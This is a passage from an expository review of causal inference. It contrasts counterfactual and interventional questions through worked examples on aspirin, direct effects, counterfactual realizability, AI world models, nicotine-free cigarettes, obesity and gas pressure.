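Their other character, Mr. B, has survived without taking the drug. He is thinking of starting it and wants to know his risk of death. The estimate is 0.2 per cent from the records and 1.6 per cent from the trial, but he is not a random member of either group. The right quantity is the probability of sufficiency, because he knows he has survived without the drug.

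The same kind of counting puts limits on Mr. B's risk. The trial implies that 32 of the 2,000 patients in the records would have died if all of them had taken the drug. Two of these are the users who died, so the other 30 are non-users. If all 30 come from the 972 non-users who survived, Mr. B's risk is 3.1 per cent. If 28 of them are the non-users who died anyway, only 2 come from the 972 survivors, and his risk is 0.2 per cent. The data do not determine where in this range his risk lies.

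Mr. B's question, however, is about the future, and an experiment could answer it. Tian and Pearl note that the right trial would give the drug to a random sample of non-users and measure how many survive. More generally, they write that we can often translate "y would have been true if x were true" into a prediction about what will happen if we do x now. This works only if the background factors stay the same between the observation and the action. They consider that reasonable for the physical characteristics of a device or a patient's genes, but less so for an economy, where shocks are constant.

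Under the interventional view, a doctor can use everything known before treatment, so Mr. B's case adds little to the argument against that view. Mr. A's case adds more, because nobody can now treat him differently.

### Effects along one path

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines the natural direct effect with cases of discrimination in mind. Suppose an employer rejects a woman. Her sex may have affected the decision indirectly through her qualifications, for instance by limiting the jobs she could get earlier. A court wants to know only whether her sex influenced the decision directly. Pearl quotes a 1996 American ruling that asks whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, age or sex and "everything else had been the same". The formula for the natural direct effect therefore changes her sex while keeping the qualifications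 she actually has.

His medical example is a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may also affect the disease. The manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still work if the side effect were removed. That depends on how each patient would respond to the drug while taking the amount of aspirin they would take without the drug. A trial that gives everyone the same dose of aspirin does not answer this, because some patients take aspirin for other reasons and would continue to do so.

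For example, suppose a drug gives a patient headaches, he takes aspirin only because of them, and the drug works for him only in combination with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect on him is zero, because without the headaches he would take no aspirin and the drug would fail. But the drug would help him in a trial that prescribed aspirin to everyone.

Two randomised groups cannot in general supply the missing information. Researchers can observe how much aspirin a patient takes without the drug only by leaving him untreated, and then they cannot observe him as a treated patient under the same conditions. Pearl adds that ordinary do-notation cannot express the question in this model. Removing the headaches the drug causes is different from setting headaches to zero, because people also get headaches for other reasons.

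He also concedes that do-notation would be enough if a more detailed model included a variable for whether the drug causes headaches, though he considers this an unnatural way to model the problem. So whether interventions can express a question may depend on which variables the modeller has included. Once chemists have made a drug without the side effect, an ordinary trial can test it. The natural direct effect is useful before then, when the company is deciding whether to develop it.

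### Two rollouts of the same world

Similar arguments have appeared in AI research. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes counterfactual reasoning as a way to find out which decision caused an outcome, whereas ordinary world models only generate possible futures. Its same-world constraint therefore requires a model to keep the hidden background of an episode fixed when it changes an action.

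Suppose half of the parcels in a warehouse are slippery in a way that a robot's camera can't detect. The robot drops every slippery parcel and holds the others, whichever side it grips them from. After the robot drops a parcel it gripped from the left, a developer asks a world model what would have happened with a grip from the right. If the model picks the parcel's friction at random again, it will show a successful lift half the time, and the developer may blame the left-side grip. If the model first infers from the drop that the parcel was slippery, it will show another drop.

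The Shanghai team writes the effect of choosing action a′ over action a in an episode with evidence e as

Δ = E[Y_a′ − Y_a | e]

Let Y be 1 for a successful lift and 0 for a drop. The model that ignores the evidence gives an expected improvement of 0.5, while the correct answer is 0.

The fresh draw does no harm if the developer only wants to choose a grip for the next parcel. Over many rollouts, both grips succeed half the time, so she correctly concludes that either will do. The same-world constraint matters when she wants to know why this parcel fell. The team says same-world comparisons are central to assigning credit for results, debugging a robot's policy and evaluating safety. Whether models that make these comparisons perform better in practice is a separate, empirical question.

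The team suggests training models on pairs of simulations that share a context but differ in one action. It concedes that a larger network does not remove the kind of ambiguity in the two-coin example. Where nobody can verify the assumptions behind a counterfactual answer, the team recommends that a model report uncertainty or bounds rather than a single confident trajectory. This is a much weaker output than a replay of the episode, but it is close to what Tian and Pearl's method gives Mr. B.

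Other calls for counterfactual world models are less specific. *World Models must live in Parallel Worlds*, a position paper from the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, argues that world models must be able to simulate alternative realities to cope with unfamiliar situations and understand causes. It describes counterfactual simulation as reasoning about "what if" scenarios. A model that accurately predicted the results of new interventions could do much of this without inferring the background of a past episode. Shen, Maksutova and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual World Models via Digital Twin-conditioned Video Diffusion*, similarly object that current models only simulate forward from what they observe. As an example, they suggest using counterfactual queries to test how robots and other physical AI systems behave under varied conditions. Many such tests are also interventional,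 since a tester can choose the conditions before the run.

### Game rules as counterfactuals

Ness, Cannizzaro and colleagues (2026), in *Multiverse Mechanica*, are more precise about why they want counterfactuals. They define a game mechanic, a set of rules such as those for using a shield, by a set of counterfactual statements. They object that there is no formal definition of learning a rule in a field where developers of video-game world models often say that a model has learned a game's rules because the clips it generates look right.

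In their combat game, an archer attacks a warrior. A warrior with a light weapon may carry a shield, but one with a heavy weapon may not. A warrior with a shield may block the attack, and a successful block prevents damage. Let W be 1 for a light weapon and 0 for a heavy one, and let S be 1 if the warrior has a shield. The statement about weapons is

P(S_{W=1} = 1, S_{W=0} = 0) ≥ ε

where ε is some number above zero. This means that there is some chance that the same warrior in the same scene would have a shield with a light weapon and none with a heavy one.

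The team says interventional statements are normally preferable, since experiments can test them, but it chose counterfactual ones because they include the condition "all else equal". Anything the weapon does not influence must therefore be identical in both versions of the scene. The developers can use this requirement to define consistency in generated clips.

The team can also test such statements in a game. They run it twice with the same starting conditions and random seeds, which determine every chance event, and change only the weapon. Over many pairs of runs, the frequencies of each pair of outcomes approach the joint distribution. Biologists cannot replay a cell's random events in this way. They can do so in a computer simulation of a cell, but the result then describes the simulation.

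When a rule has no exceptions, the counterfactual statements add little about the rule itself. If experiments show that no warrior with a heavy weapon has a shield and that some with light weapons do, the inequality above follows. The counterfactual approach also requires the rest of the scene to match, which is useful information for training. As a proof of concept, the team fine-tuned an existing generative model on one mechanic, using these paired clips and diagrams of what should stay the same.

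### Einstein's elevator

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) uses the history of physics to argue for world models. Zahavy argues that Einstein could not have found general relativity by looking for patterns in data, because Newton's theory of gravity had almost no errors to correct. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that inertial mass, which resists acceleration, equals gravitational mass, on which gravity acts. The one known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. Zahavy argues that Einstein could not have deduced the theory either, because deduction needs premises and he had to invent them.

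On Zahavy's account, Einstein found a premise by simulating a physical situation in his mind. He imagined a physicist in a closed elevator accelerating steadily through deep space. When she releases objects, the floor rushes up toward them, so they all appear to fall at the same rate whatever they are made of. She would see the same thing if the elevator were at rest on Earth. Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally equivalent. He had reached the idea through a related thought, that someone falling freely from a roof feels no gravity.

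Zahavy calls this step abduction, meaning the invention of a hypothesis to explain something. In Pearl's procedure, abduction instead means updating the background factors of a known model. Zahavy writes that to repeat Einstein's reasoning, an AI system would need to be capable of "counterfactual intervention", for which he cites Pearl. It would have to take control of a simulated elevator and cut the cable. Only watching videos would not be enough, since a video model may show an apple falling because unsupported objects usually fall in its training data, without representing gravity. Zahavy sees more promise in systems such as Genie, which generates environments that an agent can act in.

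By the strict definition, however, asking what would happen if the imagined cable were cut is an interventional question. The prepared state is an elevator hanging at rest with a physicist inside, the intervention is do(cable = cut), and the readout is what happens to a ball when she lets go of it. A counterfactual question would require an observed outcome from which to infer this particular elevator's background factors, and there is none. Someone could prepare that state, but the question seems counterfactual because no one had. Researchers now drop sealed capsules down tall towers and watch the experiments inside float.

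A counterfactual question about an elevator would concern a particular accident. If a cable snapped and a passenger died, would she have survived had the emergency brake worked? An investigator would use her injuries and the wreckage to infer how fast the elevator fell and where she was standing. Einstein needed no such evidence because he was looking for a law that applied to all elevators. The physics he used was also deterministic, so Dawid's exception for deterministic theories would cover even a question about one particular elevator.

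Zahavy's example therefore supports building models that can predict interventions in states far from their training data. This is hard, since a model trained on ordinary videos might show the ball dropping to the floor of the falling elevator, and a scientist who trusted it would derive the wrong law. But supporters of the interventional view already emphasise the need for such predictions.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin would question whether the elevator must belong to one rung or the other. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) discusses his criticism that Pearl's distinction between the upper two rungs is unjustified, and finds some support for classifying more counterfactuals as interventional. The effect of aspirin on the people who took it shows why the boundary is hard to place. Its formula refers to two different worlds, yet ordinary data on headaches can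 determine its value. The two-coin example is harder to move to the lower rung, because no data can determine its answer.

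## Counterfactual questions that an experiment can answer

Data can settle what would have happened to aspirin users without aspirin, but not what the pill did in the two-coin example. Both questions are on the counterfactual rung, so it seems wrong to call the whole rung untestable. In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) ask which counterfactual distributions are realizable, meaning that an experimenter could draw samples from them even though nobody can go back in time and treat the same unit differently. On their account, some counterfactual questions are testable and others are not.

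A quantity is identifiable if we can calculate it from the data we have and the assumptions in a causal diagram, and realizable if somebody can collect samples of it. Earlier we used headache severity to calculate that 28 per cent of the people who took aspirin would have recovered without it. Without a record of severity we could not have calculated this figure, but an experiment could still have found it.

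### What an experimenter can do to one unit

Raghavan and Bareinboim begin with three physical actions. An experimenter can select a unit at random from a population, read a variable by measuring the value that the unit's own causal mechanism produced, and randomize a variable by replacing its mechanism with a coin toss or another random device. Selecting and reading are enough to sample any observational distribution, and all three actions are enough to sample any interventional one.

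Raghavan and Bareinboim add the constraint that a unit can go through each causal mechanism at most once. A mechanism here is the physical process behind one equation of the structural causal model, such as the process by which a pill and the state of someone's body determine whether her headache clears. Once she has taken the pill, that process has run. She could skip the pill next time, but by then her background factors may have changed, for example because she has developed a tolerance to the drug. They therefore count a repeat of the experiment on her as an experiment on a new unit.

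Ordinary randomization also loses information. If a coin decides whether she takes aspirin, we don't learn what she would have chosen, which may be evidence about her headache.

### Changing a cause for only one of its effects

In 2015, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl found a way to randomize a decision maker's action while keeping the information about what she intended to do. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the procedure, in which the experimenter interrupts her just before she acts, records what she was about to do, and only then randomizes what she does.

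Suppose we do this with our 100 headaches. Fifty people reach for the aspirin, and we record this before tossing a coin for each of them. About 25 lose the toss and get no aspirin, and about 7 of those lose their headache anyway, which is the 28 per cent we calculated before. For each of these 25 people, we have recorded the treatment she would have chosen and her outcome under the other one, two facts that seem to belong to different worlds. We can observe both because choosing a treatment and recovering from a headache are separate mechanisms, and each has run once. We must assume that the interruption changes neither people's intentions nor their recovery.

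Raghavan and Bareinboim generalize the procedure and call it counterfactual randomization. In their notation, ctf-rand(X → C) fixes the value of X only as an input to the mechanism that produces its effect C. X itself keeps its natural value, which the experimenter can still read, and the other effects of X still respond to that value. The experimenter can also randomize X several times for one unit, once for each effect.

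To do this without interrupting a decision, she needs something that carries the value of X to C and that she can change. For example, an employer can infer an applicant's race from the name on a job application. Economists have sent employers made-up applications with the same qualifications but different names, to change the race that the employer perceives. Raghavan and Bareinboim call such a carrier a counterfactual mediator. Many systems have no usable carrier, so an experimenter has to establish case by case which of these actions are possible.

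### How to tell whether a distribution is realizable

Their algorithm, CTF-REALIZE, takes a counterfactual distribution, a causal diagram and a list of the actions available to the experimenter. It either produces a sample or fails, and they prove that it succeeds exactly when the distribution is realizable. It works as follows:

1. Put the variables in an order in which causes come before their effects, and select a new unit at random.
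2. Take the next variable. For every term in the distribution that depends on it, note what the term requires. The term Y_x, for example, requires every effect of X that leads to Y to receive the value x. It requires the other causes of Y to pass on their natural values.
3. Compare the requirements. If two terms need the same effect to receive different values, fail. Also fail if no available action can supply a value that a term needs.
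4. Carry out the randomizations. If the random device gives a different value from the required one, discard the unit and return to step 1. This does not bias the sample, because the device's result has nothing to do with the unit.
5. If the distribution includes the variable's own value, read it. If ordinary randomization has already erased the natural value, fail.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until no variables remain, then return the recorded values as one sample.

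For the 28 per cent, the distribution is P(Y_x′, X), where X is the person's own choice, x′ means no aspirin and Y is recovery. To sample from it, we have to feed "no aspirin" to the recovery mechanism and still be able to read her choice. Counterfactual randomization lets us do both, but in ordinary randomization the coin replaces her choice, so the algorithm fails at step 5.

Suppose we also want to know whether she recovered after following her own choice, so the distribution is P(Y_x′, X, Y). The added term Y requires the recovery mechanism to receive her own choice, but Y_x′ still requires it to receive "no aspirin". The algorithm therefore fails at step 3, whatever equipment we have. We would need this distribution to calculate the probability that aspirin caused a particular recovery.

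An experimenter who can carry out every counterfactual randomization the diagram allows can use a shortcut to check whether a distribution is realizable. She lists each term in the distribution with all its causes and notes the condition under which each must occur. The distribution is realizable if and only if no variable appears on the list under two different conditions.

Nobody can therefore sample P(Y_x, Y_x′), one unit's outcomes under two treatments, because Y appears in it twice, under different treatments. The statistician Paul Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986, and many researchers take it as an axiom. Raghavan and Bareinboim derive it from the rule that a mechanism runs at most once per unit. It explains why experiments cannot distinguish the two coin models, which differ only in how a patient's outcome with the pill relates to her outcome without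 it.

### Two outcomes of one cause

We can sometimes observe one outcome with a cause present and a different outcome with it absent, in the same person at the same time. Suppose an eye drop lowers the pressure in the eye, and a drop in one eye has no effect on the other. A doctor can treat a patient's left eye, leave the right one alone, and measure the pressure in both. If the drug is a pill that reaches both eyes through the blood, she can't do this, because the patient's blood would have to contain the drug and not contain it at the same time.

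She also can't solve the problem by leaving the blood out of her diagram. Raghavan and Bareinboim point out that the algorithm needs an accurate list of possible actions, and simplifying the diagram doesn't make it possible to give a pill to only one eye.

They apply the idea to an imaginary college that uses one program to decide admission and another to decide financial aid. The college wants to make sure that an applicant who was admitted but refused aid would also have been refused aid if she were of another race. To check this, it needs the joint distribution of the admission decision under one race and the aid decision under another. If the applicant's name is the only part of the CV that reveals race, the college can send the two programs the same CV with different names.

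They simulated 1,000 pairs of programs trained with a penalty for unfairness. The college could estimate this penalty from ordinary experiments, in which both programs see the same name. Nearly half of the pairs still differed between races by more than the 5 per cent threshold. When they trained the programs with the counterfactual measure instead, nearly all met the requirement. The simulation depends on the assumption about names, which they consider more defensible where applications are highly standardized.

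### The colour of a car

Their main example is an automated system that issues speeding tickets from traffic-camera footage. Auditors suspect that it penalizes certain car colours, perhaps because colour and speeding were correlated in its training data. Colour may also legitimately affect ticketing indirectly, if other drivers and pedestrians react differently to a red car and so change its speed. The auditors therefore want to measure the natural direct effect of colour, the quantity from Pearl's discrimination example.

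Let X be the colour, Z whether the car speeds and Y whether the system issues a ticket. The difficult quantity to estimate is P(Y_{red, Z_blue}), the probability of a ticket if the system saw a red car that moved as it would have if it were blue. An experiment that assigns drivers to red or blue cars doesn't give this probability, since the red cars may move differently. Comparing only cars that speed can also mislead if unrecorded obstacles on the road affect both a car's speed and the look of the footage, as in a later version of the example in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026).

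The auditors' solution is to edit the video. Let W be the pixels that show the car's colour. They film blue cars, recolour them red and give the clips to the system. The speed in each clip stays the same, since the car has already driven past. In symbols, they measure P(Y | X = blue, do(W = red)), and the argument that this is the quantity they want goes as follows:

- The car in the clip was blue, so its speed is Z_blue, the speed it has as a blue car.
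- The system learns the colour only from the pixels, so setting the pixels to red has the same effect on its decision as making the car red while keeping the speed fixed.
- Nothing that influences a driver's choice of colour also influences speeding or the ticket, so the result for drivers who have blue cars holds for drivers in general.

If the last assumption is doubtful, the auditors can assign the blue cars at random before they film.

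Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 drivers in randomly assigned blue cars receive 190 tickets, and 1,000 in red cars receive 260. When the auditors recolour the blue cars red in the footage, the system issues 220 tickets. The colour itself accounts for 30 of the 70 additional tickets, and the other 40 come from how people drive red cars or react to them.

The assumption about pixels is substantial. If the system also reads the number plate and looks up the car's registered colour, editing the pixels changes only part of its information. It would then be answering a different question, about a car whose appearance conflicts with its registration.

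Because the ticketing system is software, the auditors could also run the same clip through it in both colours. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, they would see both outcomes for one unit, which the constraint on mechanisms rules out for patients. The constraint is therefore an assumption about physical systems, and it fails for programs that can be rerun from an identical state. A police officer who judged the clips by eye would not be in the same state for both, because she would have seen the first version before watching the second.

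### Cigarettes without nicotine

The idea of changing only part of a cause is older. In *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, Robins and Richardson (2010) examine an example Pearl had used to defend the natural direct effect against the objection that nobody can test it. In the example, cigarette makers are about to introduce a nicotine-free cigarette. We want to predict how many heart attacks smokers would have if they all switched, using data from a trial of quitting smoking that recorded blood pressure and heart attacks.

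Pearl assumes that nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the other toxins in cigarettes do not affect blood pressure. People who smoke the new cigarette would then have the blood pressure of non-smokers and the other risks of smokers. If no unmeasured factor influences both blood pressure and heart attacks, their average risk is

Σ_z E[Y | X = 1, Z = z] · P(Z = z | X = 0)

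where X = 1 means smoking, Z is high or normal blood pressure and Y is a heart attack. Suppose that 40 per cent of smokers and 20 per cent of people who gave up have high blood pressure, and that smokers' risk of a heart attack is 10 per cent with high blood pressure and 5 per cent without. Ordinary smokers have a risk of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7 per cent. For smokers of the new cigarette, the formula gives 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 per cent.

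No experiment on smoking and blood pressure alone can test that 6 per cent, because the figure is for people who smoke but have the blood pressure they would have as non-smokers. Robins and Richardson noticed that Pearl's story nevertheless describes an ordinary intervention. They split smoking into two variables, N for nicotine and O for everything else in the smoke. N and O always had the same value in the trial, since people either smoked normal cigarettes or didn't smoke. The quantity of interest is E[Y | do(N = 0, O = 1)], the average outcome if people receive the other toxins without the nicotine. Someone who rejects counterfactuals can accept this definition and derive the same formula from the enlarged diagram. Once nicotine-free cigarettes exist, a trial can check the prediction, and if the prediction is wrong, some assumption about nicotine or the other toxins is false.

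They then construct a harder case. Suppose that nicotine is the only harmful chemical in cigarettes, and that it acts on receptors in the neck, which raises blood pressure, and on identical receptors in the heart, which damages the arteries directly. Suppose also that the body makes its own nicotine, which acts on both sets of receptors. To measure the direct effect, researchers must keep the cigarette's nicotine from reaching the neck without blocking the body's own. An imagined "nano-cage" around the cells in the neck would block both kinds, since the molecules are identical. The cage might work if chemists could attach a harmless tag to the nicotine in cigarettes, so that it caught only the tagged molecules.

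Someone who believes in "no causation without manipulation" could conclude that the direct effect has no meaning here. Someone else could reply that the critic lacks the imagination to think of a suitable intervention. Robins and Richardson do not take sides, but they recommend looking for an intervention, because the search can lead to a practical experiment or show how far-fetched the required experiment would be.

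### Interventions with updated beliefs

*Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) describes counterfactuals as essentially interventional questions about the past. On this view, we update our beliefs about the hidden factors in Pearl's abduction step, and the rest is an ordinary interventional calculation.

They conclude that any causal model with unobserved terms can answer counterfactual questions, although people often claim that only a structural causal model with deterministic equations can. The calculation does work for any such model, but the answer depends on which factors the modeller treats as hidden and which as chance. This is why the headache example gave two answers for the woman who took aspirin and recovered. If severity is the only hidden factor and the rest of recovery is chance, the probability that she would have recovered without the pill is 33 per cent.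 If U_R is also a hidden factor, the probability is 58 per cent.

We can't learn from any trial which to choose, so Lange and Kording's view explains how to compute a counterfactual but doesn't make the result testable. Testing it would require measuring the hidden factor before treatment.

### Are realizable counterfactuals just interventions?

The cigarette example suggests that a realizable counterfactual is an interventional query in a model with more variables. The traffic-camera example fits this description because the auditors measured an effect of do(W = red), and Raghavan and Bareinboim themselves call the data for that step interventional. The aspirin experiment also fits. In an appendix, Robins and Richardson add a variable X* for the treatment a person would naturally take, separate from X, the treatment she receives. The effect of treatment on the treated then compares interventions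 on X among people with the same X*.

| Counterfactual question | Variables to add | The same question as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Would people who chose aspirin have recovered without it? | Intended treatment, X* | Withhold aspirin from people who intended to take it |
| Would a blue car get a ticket if the system saw it as red? | Pixels, W | Set the pixels to red in footage of blue cars |
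| Would smokers have fewer heart attacks with non-smokers' blood pressure? | Nicotine, N, and other toxins, O | Give smokers cigarettes without nicotine |
| Would this patient, who took the pill and recovered, have recovered without it? | None that anyone could set | None |

Every realizable counterfactual has an interventional equivalent in a model with added variables. Wherever an experimenter can control the value that one effect receives from a cause, we can add a variable to the diagram for that value. This variable normally equals the cause, and counterfactual randomization becomes an ordinary intervention on it. When CTF-REALIZE succeeds, everything it returns comes from one unit that went through each mechanism once under one set of inputs. In the enlarged model, that is a sample from a single intervention.

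The argument works only if the variables we add to a model are things that an experimenter can set or record, like pixels or an intention. Otherwise, we could enlarge the two-coin model with a second copy of the patient, who doesn't take the pill. Every counterfactual would then become an intervention, even though nothing in the world corresponds to the second patient.

The translation also depends on assumptions about these variables. The footage experiment measures the effect of editing pixels, which is the direct effect of colour only if the system has no other access to the colour. The experiment doesn't check that. We also have to keep the link between each copy and the original cause. Raghavan and Bareinboim report that, in a simulated decision problem, an algorithm that treated a person's natural choice as ordinary background information did much worse than one that used this link.

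Under these conditions, the reading seems correct. It also means that whether a question is interventional or counterfactual depends partly on which variables the model includes. The constraint on mechanisms does not depend on this, and adding variables has not made any query about both outcomes of a single unit testable.

### How far experiments reach

*A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* (Yang and Bareinboim, 2025), a later paper from the same group, defines two layers between ordinary interventions and untestable counterfactuals. Layer 2.25 covers experiments that record the natural value of a cause and then give the same new value to all its effects, as in the aspirin experiment. Layer 2.5 also allows different effects to receive different values, as with the eye drops or the two college programs.

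They define a type of causal diagram for each layer that encodes only assumptions an experiment at that layer could in principle refute. A full counterfactual diagram can answer more questions because it typically also encodes assumptions about one unit's outcomes under two treatments, which no experiment can refute. They present this as a general trade-off, in which a model that can answer more questions relies on assumptions that are harder to check.

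Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026) prove that layer 2.5 also limits what we can calculate. If we assume only a causal diagram, and nothing about the form of the equations, no combination of realizable data can determine the exact value of a quantity beyond that layer, such as the probability that aspirin caused a particular recovery. To calculate that value, we need a further assumption, such as the rule that patients keep their rank.

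The data can still narrow the range. Of the 50 people who took aspirin, 24 recovered, and 14 of the 50 would have recovered without it. At most 14 of the 24 would have recovered anyway, so aspirin made the difference for at least 10 of them, or 42 per cent. It could have made the difference for all 24, if none of them would have recovered without it. Knowing who had mild headaches lowers this upper limit. Of the 10 people with mild headaches who took aspirin, 8 recovered and 6 would have recovered without it, so at least 4 would have recovered either way. Aspirin therefore made the difference for at most 20 of the 24, or 83 per cent. The 42 and 67 per cent that we calculated earlier are both within this range.

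In the 2026 paper's simulations, counterfactual data narrowed such ranges. One simulation used a version of the traffic-camera example with three colours and 10,000 samples from each experiment. Ordinary experiments left a range of values for the ticket probability that the auditors need to calculate the direct effect. With the edited footage, the range shrank to the true value, 0.686.

In another simulation, a drug addiction programme has to decide who should receive counselling, and its organisers value each kind of response differently. From ordinary trials and records, they can say only that the average benefit lies between −1.3 and 1.6, so they can't tell whether counselling is worthwhile. If they also record who would have received counselling anyway, they find a benefit between 5.7 and 11.6 for people who would not have, and between −2.5 and −0.1 for people who would. The best policy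 is therefore to reverse the usual assignments and counsel only the people who would otherwise have gone without. The model is artificial, but it shows that the right decision can depend on whether someone would have received counselling anyway, which a standard trial does not record.

### What each side gains

If every realizable counterfactual is an intervention in a larger model, supporters of the interventional view can accept all of them and still demand experiments. They can also keep Dawid's rule that models should lead to the same inferences if no observation can distinguish them. The rule doesn't apply to models that disagree about a realizable distribution, because an experiment can distinguish them. It still applies to models that differ only about one unit's outcomes under two treatments. The 2026 theorem supports Dawid's suspicion that conclusions about those outcomes depend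 on assumptions beyond the data.

Supporters of counterfactuals can reply that the small model showed which experiment to do. The auditors edited the pixels because they wanted a natural direct effect, and the nicotine-free cigarette is interesting for the same reason. Robins and Richardson had already expected sceptics to conclude that the enlarged diagrams make counterfactual assumptions unnecessary, and advocates to feel reassured that they can use those assumptions and turn to an interventional model when they need one.

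Without settling the argument, a developer could build a scientific world model p(s′ | s, a) that answers realizable counterfactual questions in the same way as any other question about an action. The actions a could include interventions on a single pathway as well as on a whole variable, and the state s could include the value a variable was about to take before somebody changed it. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) takes this approach for agents that learn by trial and error. It requires the developer to specify which experiments the agent can perform, because a counterfactual can have an exact mathematical definition even if no available experiment produces it.

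## Whether counterfactual states are well defined in science

The first premise of the case for interventions is that counterfactual states are often undefined. This premise combines three problems. The phrase "had the pressure been higher" may describe several states, or none that the laws of physics allow. And where chance plays a part, there may be no fact about what would have happened next, even from a state we can describe exactly. Only this last problem is specific to counterfactuals.

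### One temperature, two pressures

A gas in equilibrium obeys the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, to a good approximation, where P is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas in moles, T the temperature in kelvin and R a constant. One mole at 300 K and 1 atmosphere fills 24.6 litres. What would the pressure have been at 600 K?

In a rigid vessel the volume cannot change, so the pressure would have been 2 atmospheres. Under a piston that moves freely, the gas would have expanded until it balanced the outside air, doubling its volume to 49.2 litres and leaving its pressure at 1 atmosphere. If the piston had pushed against a spring, the pressure would have been between 1 and 2 atmospheres.

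Both answers obey the gas law. The law relates the four quantities, but the apparatus determines which of them responds to heating. Someone who writes a structural causal model of the gas therefore has to choose the equation that fits the apparatus. It is P = nRT/V for the rigid vessel, where the volume is given, and V = nRT/P for the piston, where the pressure is given.

Questions about the future have the same ambiguity. "What will the pressure be if I heat this gas to 600 K?" has the same two answers, as does the interventional query P(pressure | do(T = 600)). Suppose half of a world model's training records come from rigid vessels and half from pistons, but the records omit the type of apparatus. The model's best prediction is then 1 or 2 atmospheres with equal probability. If it reports only an average, it will predict 1.5, which neither apparatus produces. Its developer can solve the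 problem by including the apparatus in the state.

A vague description is harmless when the details it leaves open don't affect the readout. If the experimenter wants to know the molecules' average speed, the answer is the same for both apparatuses, because average speed in an ideal gas depends only on the temperature.

### Does obesity shorten life?

Epidemiologists have argued about a similar ambiguity in the effects of obesity. Many observational studies have linked obesity to early death. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, object that these studies don't specify which interventions on body mass index (BMI) they are comparing. BMI is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of her height in metres. Someone could lower her BMI to 20 through exercise or liposuction, and the two might affect her lifespan differently.

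Their technical complaint is that the studies violate a condition called consistency. Under consistency, if a patient took a pill and recovered, then recovery is also her value of Y_x, the outcome she would have had if a doctor had assigned her the pill. For a BMI of 20, there may be no single Y_x, because a person's outcome depends on how she reached that BMI. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* quotes them calling the counterfactual outcome under a BMI of 20 "too vague a concept".

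In an invented example, 90 of 1,000 obese patients would die within ten years if nothing changed, 60 if they all exercised until they reached a normal weight, and 80 if surgeons removed the same amount of fat. Obesity then accounts for 30 deaths compared with losing the weight through exercise, but 10 compared with losing it through surgery. A claim that obesity causes a certain number of deaths a year is therefore ambiguous unless it includes the comparison.

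*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* argues against requiring a specified intervention for every cause, because high blood pressure, high cholesterol and inherited gene variants such as BRCA1 would then no longer count as causes. Epidemiologists would study only interventions, although they have had much success studying other kinds of causes.

Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life? Or is it the Soda?*, replies that do(obesity = x) describes the smallest hypothetical change that would set obesity to x and leave everything else intact, especially the processes in the body that respond to obesity. It does not refer to diet or surgery. This change could occur in nature even if doctors can't produce it. The effects of particular methods are separate quantities, such as P(mortality | do(diet = z)). To specify the method, a researcher could define a new operator, do_a(X = x),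 where a is the means of bringing X to x.

Pearl compares obesity with pressure. Nobody can change the pressure of a gas without changing its volume, temperature or amount, but we can still ask how tyre pressure affects the smoothness of a ride. Similarly, researchers want to know the effect of smoking on cancer, even if a government can control only cigarette advertising. The effect of smoking is a biological fact that helps predict the results of many policies, and it is more stable than the effect of advertising, which varies with the culture.

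The tyre comparison works because the ride depends almost entirely on tyre pressure, whether the driver pumped in more air or the sun warmed the tyre. BMI is different, because two people with the same BMI can have very different amounts of muscle and fat. Pearl concedes that BMI is only a coarse proxy, and that a list of several factors should ideally describe obesity. But somebody then has to find the factors that affect the heart and other organs. Until they do, it is unclear what do(obesity = x) corresponds to in a patient, even though its value in the model is exact.

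Researchers can investigate whether the health effect of losing weight depends on how the weight is lost. The review *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* quotes an earlier proposal to randomly assign people to treatments that reduce weight through different mechanisms. If all the treatments improved health by similar amounts, the weight loss itself would probably be responsible. If the improvements differed, researchers would have to report the effect of each treatment separately.

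### The use of an intervention that nobody can perform

Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, argues that the effect of a variable is useful even if nobody can set it directly. Suppose a diet affects lifespan only by lowering cholesterol, and that no unmeasured factor influences both cholesterol and lifespan. Then the effect of the diet I on lifespan Y, through cholesterol X, is

E[Y | do(I)] = Σ_x P(x | do(I)) · E[Y | do(x)]

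The second factor is the effect of cholesterol itself on lifespan, so researchers can learn it from a study of one diet and use it to predict the effect of another. Suppose each one-unit drop in cholesterol adds 0.02 years of life. A diet that lowers cholesterol by 20 units should add 0.4 years, and a new one that lowers it by 30 should add 0.6. If a trial of the new diet found a gain of one year, the model would be wrong, most likely because the diet also helps in some other way. If cholesterol had no effect on lifespan, a diet that worked only through cholesterol could not lengthen life.

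Pearl accepts that do(x) does not directly predict the result of any available action in such cases. But experiments on variables that researchers can set may refute the model that produced it. He compares this with the discovery of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus.

An intervention can be informative even if it is impractical, as long as the outcome depends on the variable and not on how it is changed. When the method matters, the researcher has to specify it, and her answer is then about that method. For example, a surgeon can learn about the effects of liposuction from a trial of it, but may learn little about the effects of exercise.

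### Doubling the pressure and nothing else

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, whom Pearl quotes, points out that if a town had been hotter, its wind and air pressure and the temperature of neighbouring towns might also have had to be different. Pearl answers that the do-operator makes a minimal intervention, changing only the town's temperature and holding these other variables fixed. But in some systems, holding everything else fixed produces a state that cannot exist.

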